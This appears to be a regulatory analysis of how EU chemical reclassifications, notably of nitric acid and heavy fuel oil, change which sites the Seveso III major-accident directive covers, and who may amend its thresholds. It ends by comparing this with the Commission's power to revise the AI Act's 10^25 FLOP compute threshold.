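Official counts of Seveso sites in the UK differ by more than the change HSE forecast, so they are a poor test of that forecast. HSE expected a fall of 13 to 18 sites in Great Britain, while the Commission's charts and totals imply a rise of 16 across the UK, from 924 in 2014 to 940 in 2018. But in the summer of 2014, HSE found 947 sites in Great Britain alone, and eSPIRS had about 1,100.

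Even a perfect count would mix several causes. Some plants opened and others closed between 2014 and 2018. Substances, including nitric acid, continued to change class, and the forecasts for the 2015 changeover didn't include such cases. Amec Foster Wheeler also cite an observation from 2004 that plants often cut their stocks to escape Seveso rules. An operator who did this in 2015 would have kept a site out of the statistics even if the revision covered its old stock. HSE's forecast assumed that stocks would stay the same.

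The published EU totals can't show how many sites the 2015 change brought in or removed. Amec Foster Wheeler wrote in 2017 that no complete dataset existed on the directive's effect on site numbers across all member states. It also cited a study for the Commission in which most stakeholders consulted said it was impossible to tell whether the number of sites would change significantly. Some thought an increase more likely than a decrease, because companies were producing new toxicity data under REACH, the EU's chemical registration law.

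### Deadlines for sites that the revision brought in

To measure entries properly, a regulator would have to record why each site came into scope. The directive already draws that distinction, because an operator's deadlines depend on it. Article 3 of the European Union's directive defines three kinds of establishment:

- A "new" establishment is one that somebody builds or starts operating on or after 1 June 2015. The term also includes a site that enters the directive or switches tiers after that date because its operator changed the installations or activities, and with them the stock of dangerous substances.
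- An "existing" establishment was in scope on the last day of Seveso II and stayed in the same tier under Seveso III.
- An "other" establishment enters or switches tiers for any other reason.

Establishments whose status changes because of reclassification are called "other" establishments. HSE's *FAQs by Regulation* explains that they get more time to prepare safety reports and emergency plans because reclassification is outside the operator's control.

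| Document | "New" | "Existing" | "Other" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification and prevention policy | a reasonable time before construction, operation or the change in stock | one year from the date the directive applies (1 June 2016) | one year from the date the directive applies to the site |
| Safety report (upper tier) | as above | 1 June 2016 | two years from that date |
| Internal emergency plan, and information for the external plan (upper tier) | a reasonable time before operation or the change in stock | 1 June 2016 | two years from that date |

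Operators of existing sites didn't have to redo documents that already met the new requirements and whose contents hadn't changed. In Britain, however, HSE required every site to notify again because the old notifications listed stocks by the old chemical classes.

For an "other" establishment, the duties that follow a reclassification can take four years to complete. In the earlier example, a site with 200 tonnes of a formerly "harmful" liquid entered the upper tier on 1 June 2015. The operator had until June 2016 to notify the authorities and write a prevention policy, and until June 2017 to deliver the safety report, the internal emergency plan and the information for the external one. The authorities then had two years from receiving that information to draw up the external plan. If the operator and the authorities used all the time allowed, people living nearby had no external emergency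 plan until June 2019.

If the operator had instead bought the 200 tonnes a month later, for a site with no other dangerous substances, the site would have been a "new" establishment. The notification, policy, safety report and internal plan would have been due before the delivery, although the danger to the neighbours would have been the same. The Article 5 duty to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences has no grace period in either case.

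Delays like these can make compliance look worse than it is. At the end of 2014, 407 upper-tier sites in the EU had no external emergency plan. Amec Foster Wheeler attribute part of the recent decline in coverage to newly classified sites whose deadlines hadn't yet passed.

The deadlines for "other" establishments also apply when a reclassification after the 2015 changeover brings a site into scope. HSE's guidance expressly includes changes to the classification of a single substance.

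None of the three definitions covers a site that leaves. Once its stock no longer reaches any threshold, the site is no longer an establishment under the directive, and the operator's Seveso duties end without a transition period. For the 24 to 30 British sites that HSE expected to leave, the directive's inspection requirements could end on the day the new classification took effect.

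## Nitric acid and heavy fuel oil: substances moved by reclassification

The 2015 changeover replaced the whole classification system at once. Reclassifying a single substance can also change which sites Seveso III covers, because Annex I refers to the current version of CLP. For mixtures, Note 2 to Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) refers to the concentration limits in CLP "or its latest adaptation to technical progress", meaning the Commission regulations that update CLP. The UK Government's 2015 regulations are more explicit, requiring the relevant parts of CLP "to be read as amended from time to time".

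Seveso II worked in much the same way. On 31 October 2005 an update to Britain's official classification list moved chromium trioxide, a chemical used in electroplating, from "toxic" to "very toxic". HSE's *COMAH Application at surface treatment sites* explains that regulators used this list to apply COMAH, the British regulations that implement Seveso. Plating works then had to compare their stocks with a threshold of 5 tonnes instead of 50.

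### How an official classification changes

Annex VI of CLP contains a table of official ("harmonised") classifications, which suppliers throughout the EU must use. An entry changes in four steps:

1. Somebody, usually a national authority, sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a proposal with the evidence for it.
2. The agency invites comments, and its Committee for Risk Assessment adopts an opinion.
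3. The Commission amends the table. CLP empowers it to do so "without undue delay", according to a draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021).
4. About a year and a half later, the new classification becomes compulsory for suppliers, and Seveso operators have to redo their sums.

None of these steps includes a decision about whether more sites should come under Seveso.

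### The 2013 opinion on nitric acid

Nitric acid is a bulk chemical, and about three quarters of it goes into ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Its official entry used to cover only corrosion and, from a strength of 65%, oxidation (it can make a fire worse). Annex I has no category for corrosive substances, so acid below 65% didn't count towards the Seveso thresholds.

In 2012 Germany proposed adding Category 1, the most severe category of inhalation toxicity, to nitric acid's classification. ECHA's committee agreed on 31 May 2013 in its *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of nitric acid* (2013). The main evidence was a set of rat experiments, published in 1954, that used fuming acid, which is more than 80% strong and gives off toxic nitrogen dioxide. The concentrations that killed half the rats in 30 minutes were 310 and 334 ppm. CLP's limits assume four hours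 of exposure, so Germany divided these figures by four, which gave about 0.2 mg/litre, within the Category 1 limit of 0.5 mg/litre for vapours.

A trade association objected that fuming nitric acid and ordinary nitric acid are different products. Ordinary distillation can't make the acid stronger than about 68%, because at that strength the vapour has the same composition as the liquid. The association wanted Category 1 to apply only above 70%, and Category 4, which is outside Seveso, to apply to anything weaker. Germany replied that a cleaning product containing only 25% nitric acid had poisoned people. In almost a quarter of the 134 cases German poison centres had reported, the symptoms came from inhalation.

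### What the opinion meant for diluted acid

CLP has a formula for mixtures, so that suppliers don't have to test every strength. If nitric acid is the only toxic ingredient, the formula reduces to

LC50 of the solution = LC50 of the acid ÷ the acid's share of the solution

If the acid is assigned a value of 0.2 mg/litre, the calculated value for a 40% solution is 0.5 mg/litre, the upper limit of Category 1. A 10% solution has a value of 2 mg/litre, the limit of Category 2, and a 2% solution has a value of 10 mg/litre, the limit of Category 3. Wilday and colleagues give these boundaries in their analysis of the opinion. Acid of 40% or more would have had thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes, and weaker solutions, down to 2%, would have had thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes.

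Using information from trade associations and chemical companies, the UK researchers estimated that 40 to 80 British sites would come under Seveso for the first time, about a tenth of them directly in the upper tier. Another 20 or so would move up from the lower tier. HSE expected at most 17 sites to enter from the whole 2015 changeover, so nitric acid alone would have brought in more than twice as many. Only two companies make the acid in the UK, but many kinds of business use it, including steel finishers, dairies, microelectronics manufacturers and large farms.

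Wilday and colleagues doubted that weaker nitric acid belonged under a law on major accidents. A leak can cause a major accident through toxicity alone only if it produces a large cloud, and ordinary 68% acid evaporates slowly. At 20 °C, white fuming acid has a vapour pressure of 8,300 pascals, while the nitric acid in a 68% solution contributes only 390 pascals. A still pool of the 68% solution should therefore release about a twentieth as much nitric acid vapour as a similar pool of fuming acid.

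However, spilled fuming acid reacts at once with moisture and the surface it lands on, releasing nitrogen oxides and heat. Concentrated acid does the same to a lesser extent, and even weak acid can react violently with metals or organic material. The researchers concluded only that major-hazard treatment "may not" be justified at concentrations of 67% and below, and they wanted a search of accident records to test this. They suggested nitric acid as a test case for Article 4, the directive's route for excluding substances that can't cause a major accident.

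### The rat study and the split at 70%

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1221* (2015) put most of the committee's opinion into CLP but left out acute toxicity because new data had become available. Industry had argued that toxicity doesn't fall in proportion to dilution, and the chemical company BASF had run a new study to measure it at a concentration of about 70%.

ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of nitric acid* (2018) describes an experiment in which ten rats breathed 2.65 mg of nitric acid per litre of air for four hours. This was the highest concentration of vapour that 70% acid could produce without also forming droplets. One rat died, so the LC50 had to be above 2.65 mg/L, and the committee placed nitric acid in Category 3, which runs from 2 to 10 mg/L.

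The test guideline calls for at least three concentrations, and BASF used one. One national authority also questioned the death count, because animals in severe and lasting distress should count as dead and four of the survivors had lost the tips of their noses. The laboratory's study director answered that the injuries were scabs 2 to 3 mm wide, with healthy skin underneath, and that no survivor had met the criteria for humane killing. The committee accepted this explanation. Even if those four had counted as dead, the total would have been five of the ten rats and the LC50 would have been around 2.65, still in Category 3.

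Germany then proposed two entries for nitric acid, split at a concentration of 70%, and the committee agreed in June 2018. Industry had asked for the classification to be tied to vapour pressure, which would have left acid below about 53–55% with no toxicity class. The committee refused because CLP describes a substance's intrinsic hazards and because someone had died after inhaling 34% acid.

Annex I of Seveso III uses the classification made for warning labels, which doesn't account for how fast a substance evaporates. That omission makes sense for a label, but Seveso is about what a leak could do to people some distance away, and the rate of evaporation matters a great deal to that.

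The European Commission adopted both entries on 19 May 2020 in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1182*. They became compulsory on 1 March 2022, almost ten years after Germany's first proposal. The table shows the lower- and upper-tier thresholds in tonnes for each strength.

| Strength of acid | Original entry | 2013 opinion | Final entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| over 70% | 50 / 200 (oxidising) | 5 / 20 | 5 / 20 |
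| 65–70% | 50 / 200 (oxidising) | 5 / 20 | 50 / 200 |
| 40–65% | none | 5 / 20 | 50 / 200 |
| 26.5–40% | none | 50 / 200 | 50 / 200 |
| 2–26.5% | none | 50 / 200 | none |
| under 2% | none | none | none |

The 26.5% boundary comes from the dilution formula, because 2.65 ÷ 0.265 = 10, the upper limit of Category 3. It probably excludes most dairies. In ECHA's *Comments and response to comments on CLH proposal on nitric acid*, the European dairy association pointed out that dairies use nitric acid only in cleaning blends at lower concentrations.

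Suppose a site stores 60 tonnes of 60% nitric acid and nothing else that counts toward the Seveso III thresholds. All 60 tonnes count, including the water, because Annex I treats a classified mixture like a pure substance.

- Under the original entry, the acid had no Seveso category, so the site was out of scope.
- Under the 2013 opinion, the LC50 is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33 mg/litre, which is Category 1. The site has 60/20 = 3 times the upper-tier quantity, so it is in the upper tier.
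- Under the final entry, the LC50 is 2.65 ÷ 0.6 = 4.4 mg/litre, which is Category 3. The site has 60/50 = 1.2 times the lower-tier quantity and 60/200 = 0.3 times the upper-tier quantity, so it is in the lower tier.

A supplier's data sheet for acid of this strength, Fertiberia's *Nitric Acid 60%* (2024), has the Category 3 classification.

### Sites that the acid's new class affected

Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England, moved into the upper tier in 2017. Sellafield Ltd's *Lowering chemical hazards across Sellafield* attributes the move to the changed classification of nitric acid, with no change in the site's operations. The company had to produce a large safety report and organise an off-site emergency plan for chemical accidents. When Sellafield stopped reprocessing nuclear fuel, it needed less acid, and the company cut its stock from more than 1,280 tonnes to less than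 200 tonnes, the upper-tier threshold for Category 3. The site is now back in the lower tier.

The date is puzzling because the EU had no official toxicity class for nitric acid in 2017. The likely explanation is that suppliers must classify hazards themselves where the official entry doesn't cover them. CF Industries' *Nitric Acid 26% < Concentration < 65%*, a data sheet from August 2017, already lists the acid as Category 1. If self-classification explains the date, the older data changed a site's tier even though the Commission had decided to wait for better data.

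In the Czech Republic, the change for nitric acid came with the official entry. The Ministry of the Environment's *Nová klasifikace kyseliny dusičné a následné kroky* (2022) told operators that reclassification was not a change in the type or amount of a substance, so it didn't trigger the usual duty to submit updated safety documents within six months. Operators still had to recheck their tier and inform the regional authority.

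The ministry warned that a site could move up a tier even if the acid's own thresholds stayed at 50 and 200 tonnes. For example, a site might hold 100 tonnes of 68% acid and 120 tonnes of a non-flammable toxic liquid in category H2. The acid used to count only as a physical hazard, at 100/200 = 0.5 of the upper-tier quantity, and the liquid as a health hazard, at 120/200 = 0.6. The acid now counts as a health hazard too, which raises the health total to 1.1 and puts the site in the upper tier.

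The ministry named seven sites as the main ones affected. One of them, run by the state mining company DIAMO, had 1,110 tonnes of nitric acid and was in the lower tier. If the acid's concentration is between 26.5% and 65%, it did not count toward the thresholds before reclassification, and afterward it amounted to more than five times the upper-tier quantity.

### Heavy fuel oil gets its own entry

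Industry got the classification of nitric acid changed. For heavy fuel oil, the thick refinery residue that ships and large boilers burn, lawmakers changed Seveso instead of the classification.

For years it was unclear how toxic heavy fuel oil is to aquatic life. Concawe, the European oil industry's environmental research body, wrote in a 2011 report that most of the existing test results were no use for classification. Newer tests showed that some heavy fuel oils are toxic enough for the strictest environmental category, which has thresholds of 100 and 200 tonnes, far less than a single storage tank can hold.

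While negotiating Seveso III, Parliament and the Council put heavy fuel oil under an existing named entry, "petroleum products", with lower- and upper-tier thresholds of 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. Seveso III would not apply until June 2015, so its Article 30 also added the fuel to the same entry in Seveso II from February 2014. Irish regulations of the time (Irish Statute Book) give the purpose as avoiding the "likely and unintended inclusion of certain establishments". A depot with 2,000 tonnes of the fuel had ten times the upper-tier quantity under the environmental category. Under the named entry, it has 80% of the lower-tier quantity and is out of scope unless its other stocks make up the difference.

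HSE's impact assessment, as quoted in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Amending COMAH 1999 to align the thresholds for Heavy Fuel Oil* (2013), credits the UK with having "lobbied and secured Article 30" and expects a significant number of sites to leave the regime. It also calls the savings "largely theoretical", because regulators were not actively enforcing the old thresholds. HSE's *Competent Authority guidance on heavy fuel oil (HFO)* confirmed that regulators would not enforce them at sites that held less than 2,500 tonnes and were about to leave the regime. The change of classification had brought these sites into scope with little practical effect.

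The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, objected that the savings were real only if the old rules would otherwise have been enforced, and that HSE had to decide whether they would have been. The committee also noted that HSE had not assessed the effect on the environment. This was a fair criticism, since the lower-tier threshold was rising 25-fold and the upper-tier threshold 125-fold for a fuel that had just turned out to be more harmful than its old classification implied.

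The producer Neste's data sheet, *Heavy fuel oil 180...380, sulphur grade* (2025), still puts the fuel in the strictest category for both short- and long-term harm to aquatic life. The nitric acid opinion came ten months after the EU adopted Seveso III, too late for negotiators to add a similar entry for the acid.

### M-factors and very toxic ingredients

The rule for mixtures can have the same kind of effect as a new classification. Under CLP, a mixture normally falls into the strictest category for short-term harm to aquatic life if at least 25% of it consists of substances in that category. For especially toxic ingredients, CLP multiplies their share by an "M-factor". The factor is 1 for an LC50 between 0.1 and 1 mg/litre and rises tenfold with each tenfold drop in the LC50.

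The European Commission's 2020 regulation gave zinc pyrithione, an antifungal and antifouling agent, a factor of 1,000 for short-term toxicity. A product therefore reaches the category if it contains at least 0.025% zinc pyrithione (25% ÷ 1,000). A warehouse could enter the lower tier with 100 tonnes of such a product, containing 25 kg of zinc pyrithione in total.

Both CLP and the system it replaced set special limits for very toxic ingredients in mixtures, although Wilday and colleagues present CLP's version, the M-factor, as new. The limits didn't always match, as the Commission's 2015 regulation shows for the pesticide fenpyroximate, which it lists under both systems. The old system put a mixture in the strictest environmental class if it contained at least 0.25% of the pesticide. CLP divides a 25% limit by the M-factor. Fenpyroximate's factor of 100 for short-term harm gives the same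 0.25% limit, but its factor of 1,000 for long-term harm lowers the limit to 0.025%. Annex I's strictest environmental category covers both kinds of harm, so the switch to CLP moved mixtures with between 0.025% and 0.25% of the pesticide from a milder class into that category. Coverage can change again whenever a substance gets a higher factor.

### Later changes to CLP

In 2023 the Commission added new hazard classes to CLP for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and for substances that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or spread through water. These classes don't affect Seveso's coverage, because Annex I names the types of hazard that count. The list in the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard Categories (COMAH Regulations 2015)* includes acute toxicity, damage to specific organs from a single exposure, fire and explosion hazards, and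 harm to aquatic life, but none of the new classes. Covering a new type of hazard would require an amendment to Annex I, even though a substance can move between the listed categories automatically.

Disputes about the listed categories matter more. When the Commission adopted the final nitric acid entries in 2020, it held back two other classifications because of new data, as it had done with nitric acid in 2015. One was for 2-butoxyethanol, a common solvent in Category 4 for inhalation toxicity. Any stricter inhalation category would have brought it under Seveso.

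The other was solid lead, which the committee wanted to give the same environmental classification as lead powder, in the strictest category. That would have put a site with 200 tonnes of lead ingots in the upper tier. The Commission asked the committee for a revised opinion, citing scientific reasons, including that solid lead dissolves more slowly than powder. The regulation's preamble doesn't mention Seveso.

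Great Britain now keeps its own list of official classifications, so a chemical can be classified differently there and in the EU. The Chemical Industries Association's *GB mandatory classification and labelling (GB MCL) decision* (2025) reports new or revised entries for 46 substances. These became compulsory on 15 August 2026. Ministers approved them partly because impact and policy assessments had found no significant effects.

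## Who may amend Seveso's list of substances and quantities

A new classification can make Seveso III apply to sites that pose little danger of a major accident, or stop it applying to sites that are still dangerous. Correcting either result means amending Annex I, which only Parliament and the Council can do. The Commission proposes the amendment, and both institutions must approve the same text under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure.

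The Commission has more freedom to amend Annexes II to VI, which Article 25 of the directive lets it adapt to technical progress by delegated act. These annexes cover safety reports, safety management systems, emergency plans, information for the public and the criteria for reporting accidents. The Commission may not use this power to substantially change the duties of operators or member states.

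The Commission also amends the official classifications in CLP. It can't lower the thresholds for category H2, but it can move a substance from H2 to H1, where the thresholds are a tenth as high, if the toxicity data support the move.

### What the Commission asked for in 2010

The European Commission's 2010 proposal, COM(2010) 781, would have let it adapt all the annexes by delegated act, including Annex I. It expected CLP and later changes to it to add or remove substances "irrespective of whether or not they present a major accident hazard". The proposal therefore included three ways to correct the results:

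- The Commission could exempt a substance throughout the EU by listing it in a new Part 3 of Annex I.
- A national authority could exempt an individual site from most of the directive if conditions there, such as the packaging or location of the substance, ruled out a major accident. The operator would still have had to notify the authority and take all necessary safety measures.
- A member state could act against a dangerous substance that Annex I didn't cover, and the Commission could then add the substance for the whole EU.

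The proposal also gave the Commission until June 2013 to write the criteria for exemptions. The criteria were to go into a new Annex VII, which the proposal left blank.

Parliament's environment committee objected to much of this. Parltrack's record of the negotiations, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, gives its reasons. The committee considered Annexes I and VII "fundamental elements" of the directive. It wanted changes to them to go through the legislature, because amending the categories or named substances could greatly alter the law's scope. It saw little need for the Commission to add substances quickly, since a member state that identified a danger could act on its own in the meantime.

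The committee did accept delegated acts for Part 3, reasoning that exemptions there would affect only very specific situations. It would also have let the Commission lower existing thresholds by delegated act. This is hard to reconcile with its other reasons, because lowering a threshold can bring as many sites under the directive as adding a substance.

The negotiations spanned three Council presidencies, according to the European Parliament's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (2012), a summary of the final act. Parliament approved the compromise by 593 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions. The table shows who could have made each kind of change at each stage.

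| Change | Commission's proposal | Parliament's committee | Adopted directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower a threshold | Commission | Commission | legislature |
| Raise a threshold | Commission | legislature | legislature |
| Add a substance | Commission | legislature | legislature |
| Exempt a substance across the EU | Commission | Commission | legislature, after a Commission assessment |
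| Set the criteria for exemptions | Commission | legislature | legislature, in Article 4 |
| Exempt a single site | national authority | national authority, but only from some upper-tier duties | nobody |
| Adapt Annexes II to VI | Commission | Commission | Commission |

The final text gives the Commission less power than even the committee had accepted. Parltrack's summary of the compromise doesn't explain why. Member states were still discussing single-site exemptions and the use of delegated acts in 2011, so some of the resistance may have come from the Council.

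The European Parliament's summary still lists adapting Annex I to deal with substances wrongly included or excluded as one of the directive's main objectives. The negotiators kept that objective but removed all three mechanisms the Commission had designed to achieve it.

### Essential elements and Article 290

The committee's phrase "fundamental elements" resembles the wording of Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which governs delegated acts. Under that article, a law may empower the Commission to supplement or amend the law's non-essential elements, but only the legislature may decide the essential ones. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power.

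Article 290 also provides for two safeguards, and Article 26 of Seveso III uses both:

- **Objection.** Parliament or the Council has two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two months. If one of them objects, the act doesn't enter into force.
- **Revocation.** Either institution can end the Commission's power at any time. Delegated acts already in force remain valid.

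The power under Seveso III began in August 2012 and runs for five years at a time. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least four months before a period ends. On that schedule, the current period ends in August 2027.

The treaty doesn't define an essential element. In a September 2012 ruling on rules for patrolling sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that provisions are essential if adopting them requires political choices between conflicting interests. The quantities in Annex I arguably meet that test, since setting them requires weighing the safety of people living near the sites against costs to operators.

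But the legislature doesn't always treat the numbers that determine a law's coverage as essential. It let the Commission amend the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, and Parliament's committee was willing to delegate some changes to Seveso's Annex I. Reserving all of Annex I for the legislature looks more like a political decision than a clear requirement of Article 290.

### How a substance can leave Annex I

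Article 4 is what remains of the Commission's correction mechanisms. It works as follows:

1. The Commission starts an assessment on its own initiative, or because a member state has notified it that a substance poses no major-accident hazard. A notification obliges the Commission to carry out the assessment. Companies and trade associations can't trigger one themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Commission.
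2. A member state that sends a notification has to justify it with data on the substance. These include its toxicity, vapour pressure, boiling point, reactivity and effects on the environment, and the conditions it might be exposed to in an accident such as a fire.
3. The Commission assesses whether it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a release that could create a major accident, in normal conditions or in abnormal ones that people can reasonably foresee. It has to base this on at least one of three characteristics: the substance's physical form, its inherent properties (especially how it would disperse) or, for a mixture, the maximum concentration. It should also consider standard packaging where appropriate.
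4. If the substance passes, the Commission proposes a law to exclude it, "if appropriate".
5. Parliament and the Council decide. Because Seveso III is a directive, member states then have to change their national laws.

Article 4 sets no deadline for any of these steps. Parliament's committee had wanted the Commission to check within six months of each update to CLP whether Annex I needed adapting. The compromise contains only a statement in the preamble that assessments should "start swiftly", particularly after a change of classification.

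The test is also much stricter than the one the legislature applied to its own corrections in 2012. The legislature gave methyl acrylate and heavy fuel oil higher thresholds without requiring proof that they could not cause a major accident. Heavy fuel oil would surely have failed that test, since a large spill could seriously damage a river. Article 4 allows only complete exclusion, so it cannot be used to raise the threshold for a substance that is dangerous only in larger amounts. The Commission can still propose a higher threshold under its general right to propose laws.

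### What has happened under Article 4

The Commission began work on an assessment method soon after the directive was adopted. EU Monitor's *Seveso expert group* lists a meeting on the subject in February 2013. The consultancy AMEC, with the French risk institute INERIS and EU-VRi, then developed a method for the Commission.

AMEC's *Final report Annex 3* (2014) covers how the method assesses harm to the environment. The assessor first works out which major accidents are possible with the substance. If its physical and chemical properties don't rule them all out, the assessor can model the consequences. An exclusion would apply at every site in the EU, so the assessor has to model the worst conditions found anywhere in the EU and may need to run many scenarios.

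AMEC reviewed Czech, Swedish, British, Spanish and Dutch methods, among others, and found it difficult to recommend any of them. Some are simple scoring systems, and others model how a chemical spreads through water. Good environmental data were often lacking, and the surroundings of Seveso sites vary enormously. Because some sites are in internationally protected nature areas, a substance toxic to aquatic life could be excluded on environmental grounds only if it would be harmless even when leaked into one of the most sensitive habitats in Europe. Such an exclusion is therefore very unlikely.

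There is no sign that the Commission has excluded, or even formally assessed, any substance under Article 4. Its reports on how the directive is working are supposed to take Article 4 into account, but neither the first (2021) nor the second (2025) mentions it. Wilday and colleagues had proposed nitric acid as a test case, but industry got the acid's classification changed instead.

In Article 29, the legislature also required the Commission to assess more broadly whether the directive's scope needed amending, in a first report due in September 2020. The Commission published the report a year late and postponed the assessment to 2023, when data for 2019 to 2022 would be available. The second report contains those data but no assessment of the scope or proposal to amend the directive. It calls the safety of batteries and hydrogen, especially in storage, a critical concern, and recommends that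 authorities and experts share knowledge and good practice.

The Commission also began a wider effort in 2025 to simplify environmental law. Its call for evidence, as quoted by the campaign group ClientEarth, listed the circular economy, industrial emissions and waste management, but not major accidents. According to *Seveso Directive Anniversary*, a post on the safety blog SAFTENG, the Commission reaffirmed its commitment to the directive in July 2026, on the 50th anniversary of the Seveso accident, and spoke of adapting to risks from cybersecurity and the energy transition. The post doesn't mention any plan to amend Annex I.

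### Democratic control over scope

The argument for leaving Annex I to the legislature is most convincing for the thresholds of whole categories. Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's plan to cover Category 3 toxicity through the skin, which the UK authorities expected to add 55 sites in the UK alone. If the Commission had been able to amend Annex I by delegated act, it could have tried to reverse that decision a few years later. Either institution could have objected, but only by a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

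Predictability for operators is a weaker argument, because their chemicals may be reclassified out of H2 even though they can rely on its 50-tonne threshold staying the same.

Parliament and the Council have some control over classifications, because the Commission now amends the CLP table by delegated act and either institution can object. But they can only reject the whole act, which may cover dozens of substances. CLP also classifies substances by how hazardous they are, regardless of the effect on Seveso sites. An objection meant to keep a few warehouses out of Seveso would also delay new warning labels for every other substance in the act.

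### The time it takes to correct the scope

One objection to this arrangement is that a new classification changes the scope automatically, while a correction takes a full legislative procedure. But classification is often slow, so the Commission has plenty of warning and could start an Article 4 assessment before the new classification is final. The process took almost ten years for nitric acid. For lead, ECHA's committee adopted its opinion on the environmental classification in November 2018 and was discussing it again in 2021.

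The difficulty is what happens after that. A rough timeline, counted from the day the Commission adopts a new classification, shows how little time there is for a correction:

| Months after adoption | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| about 18 | The classification becomes compulsory, and new sites enter Seveso |
| about 30 | Their operators must have sent a notification and written a prevention policy |
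| about 42 | Upper-tier operators must have submitted a safety report |

Seveso III took just over 18 months from proposal to adoption. Member states then had 19 months to put its most urgent correction, the one for heavy fuel oil, into national law. At that pace, if the Commission proposed an exclusion the day it adopted the classification, the exclusion would take effect about 37 months later. By then, operators would have notified the authorities and written their policies, and many would have paid for most of a safety report. If the Commission made the proposal six months later, the exclusion would take effect after the report was due.

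A delegated act could have been quicker. The objection period lasts at most four months, so if member states had the same 19 months to change national law, the exclusion would take effect after about 23 months, before any of the paperwork was due. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Seveso III was a complete revision and a law about one substance should be simpler. Parliament and the Council could also give member states less time. Still, most of the difference comes from the legislative procedure. The committee's version would have avoided that procedure for exemptions while leaving the legislature in charge of adding substances.

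Corrections are just as slow when a reclassification removes a substance that should have stayed. The Commission's proposal included a procedure for adding substances, but Article 4 covers only exclusions. This gap matters more for safety, because a site's duties under the directive end as soon as it falls out of scope, and restoring them across the EU takes a new law.

Member states can fill that gap, since the EU treaties let them adopt stricter environmental rules than the EU's. A government could keep inspecting a site that no longer falls under Seveso and keep requiring a prevention policy there. But it has no right to relax the directive for a site that was brought under it by mistake. British regulators relaxed it for heavy fuel oil only informally, so operators had no legal certainty until the amendment took effect.

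## The Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold

Parliament and the Council kept control of Seveso III's threshold quantities, but the AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act and requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. As of December 2026, the threshold has remained at 10^25 FLOP since the Act entered into force in August 2024.

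### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their use, and developers of the underlying models only had to cooperate with the companies that built systems on them, as Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, days before the member states agreed their negotiating position. Whether to regulate the models themselves then became one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations. Germany and France opposed any such rules because they expected them to disadvantage their own developers, according to *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

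The negotiators agreed on 8 December 2023 to place light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with systemic risk. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that a compromise text from the last days of the talks included the figure of 10^25. Kutterer writes that the Commission and the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, guided this part of the agreement.

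Commission officials told journalists after the deal that the compute threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. According to a TechCrunch report on the briefing, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the officials said legislators had not discussed whether it would cover particular models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. The officials called it an initial threshold and expected to combine it with other benchmarks later.

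Outside observers disagreed about the threshold from the start. The day after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker called it too high and said that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker, 2023). But Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it anticipated, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run. He guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. The Commission later put the cost of reaching the threshold higher, at tens of millions of euros.

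Both could be right, since Hacker was counting the models that existed in 2023 and Clark was thinking about the ones to come.

### What Article 51(3) requires

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". "Shall" makes this a duty as well as a power, but the duty applies only when a change is necessary, and the Commission makes the initial decision about whether it is. The article sets no deadline, formula or fixed review date. By contrast, the Commission must check every year whether the Act's list of high-risk uses needs changing.

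The European Commission has described its obligation in different ways. In March 2025, its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* said the Commission "may" update the threshold. Its General FAQ says the Commission "must" adjust the threshold when necessary, which is closer to the law.

The article gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford 10^25 operations, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The article does not limit the Commission to changes in one direction.

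The Commission can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to assess a model's capabilities. In the March 2025 document, it gave changing the threshold's value and introducing additional thresholds as two examples of possible updates. It probably could not abolish the compute threshold, since the wording refers to amending and supplementing.

The Commission may amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but only paragraph 2 contains a number. Paragraph 1 contains the general test of high-impact capabilities and the power to designate individual models. Perhaps the drafters expected the Commission to attach benchmark scores to the general test.

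Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, isn't binding but helps to interpret the article. It calls the figure an initial threshold and says that it should be adjusted over time, without the words "when necessary". Under the recital, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should consult scientists, industry and civil society. Any new threshold should also be a strong predictor of how general and capable a model is and of the systemic risk that comes with it. An updated compute threshold could therefore still fail to meet this standard if compute had become a weak predictor.

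### How the Commission would make the change

The procedure is in Article 97, which the European Commission's *Article 97* shows as amended in July 2026:

1. The Commission consults experts designated by each member state. They advise on the draft but can't veto it.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.
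4. If neither objects, the new threshold enters into force.

The table compares this with the Commission's power over the less important annexes of Seveso III.

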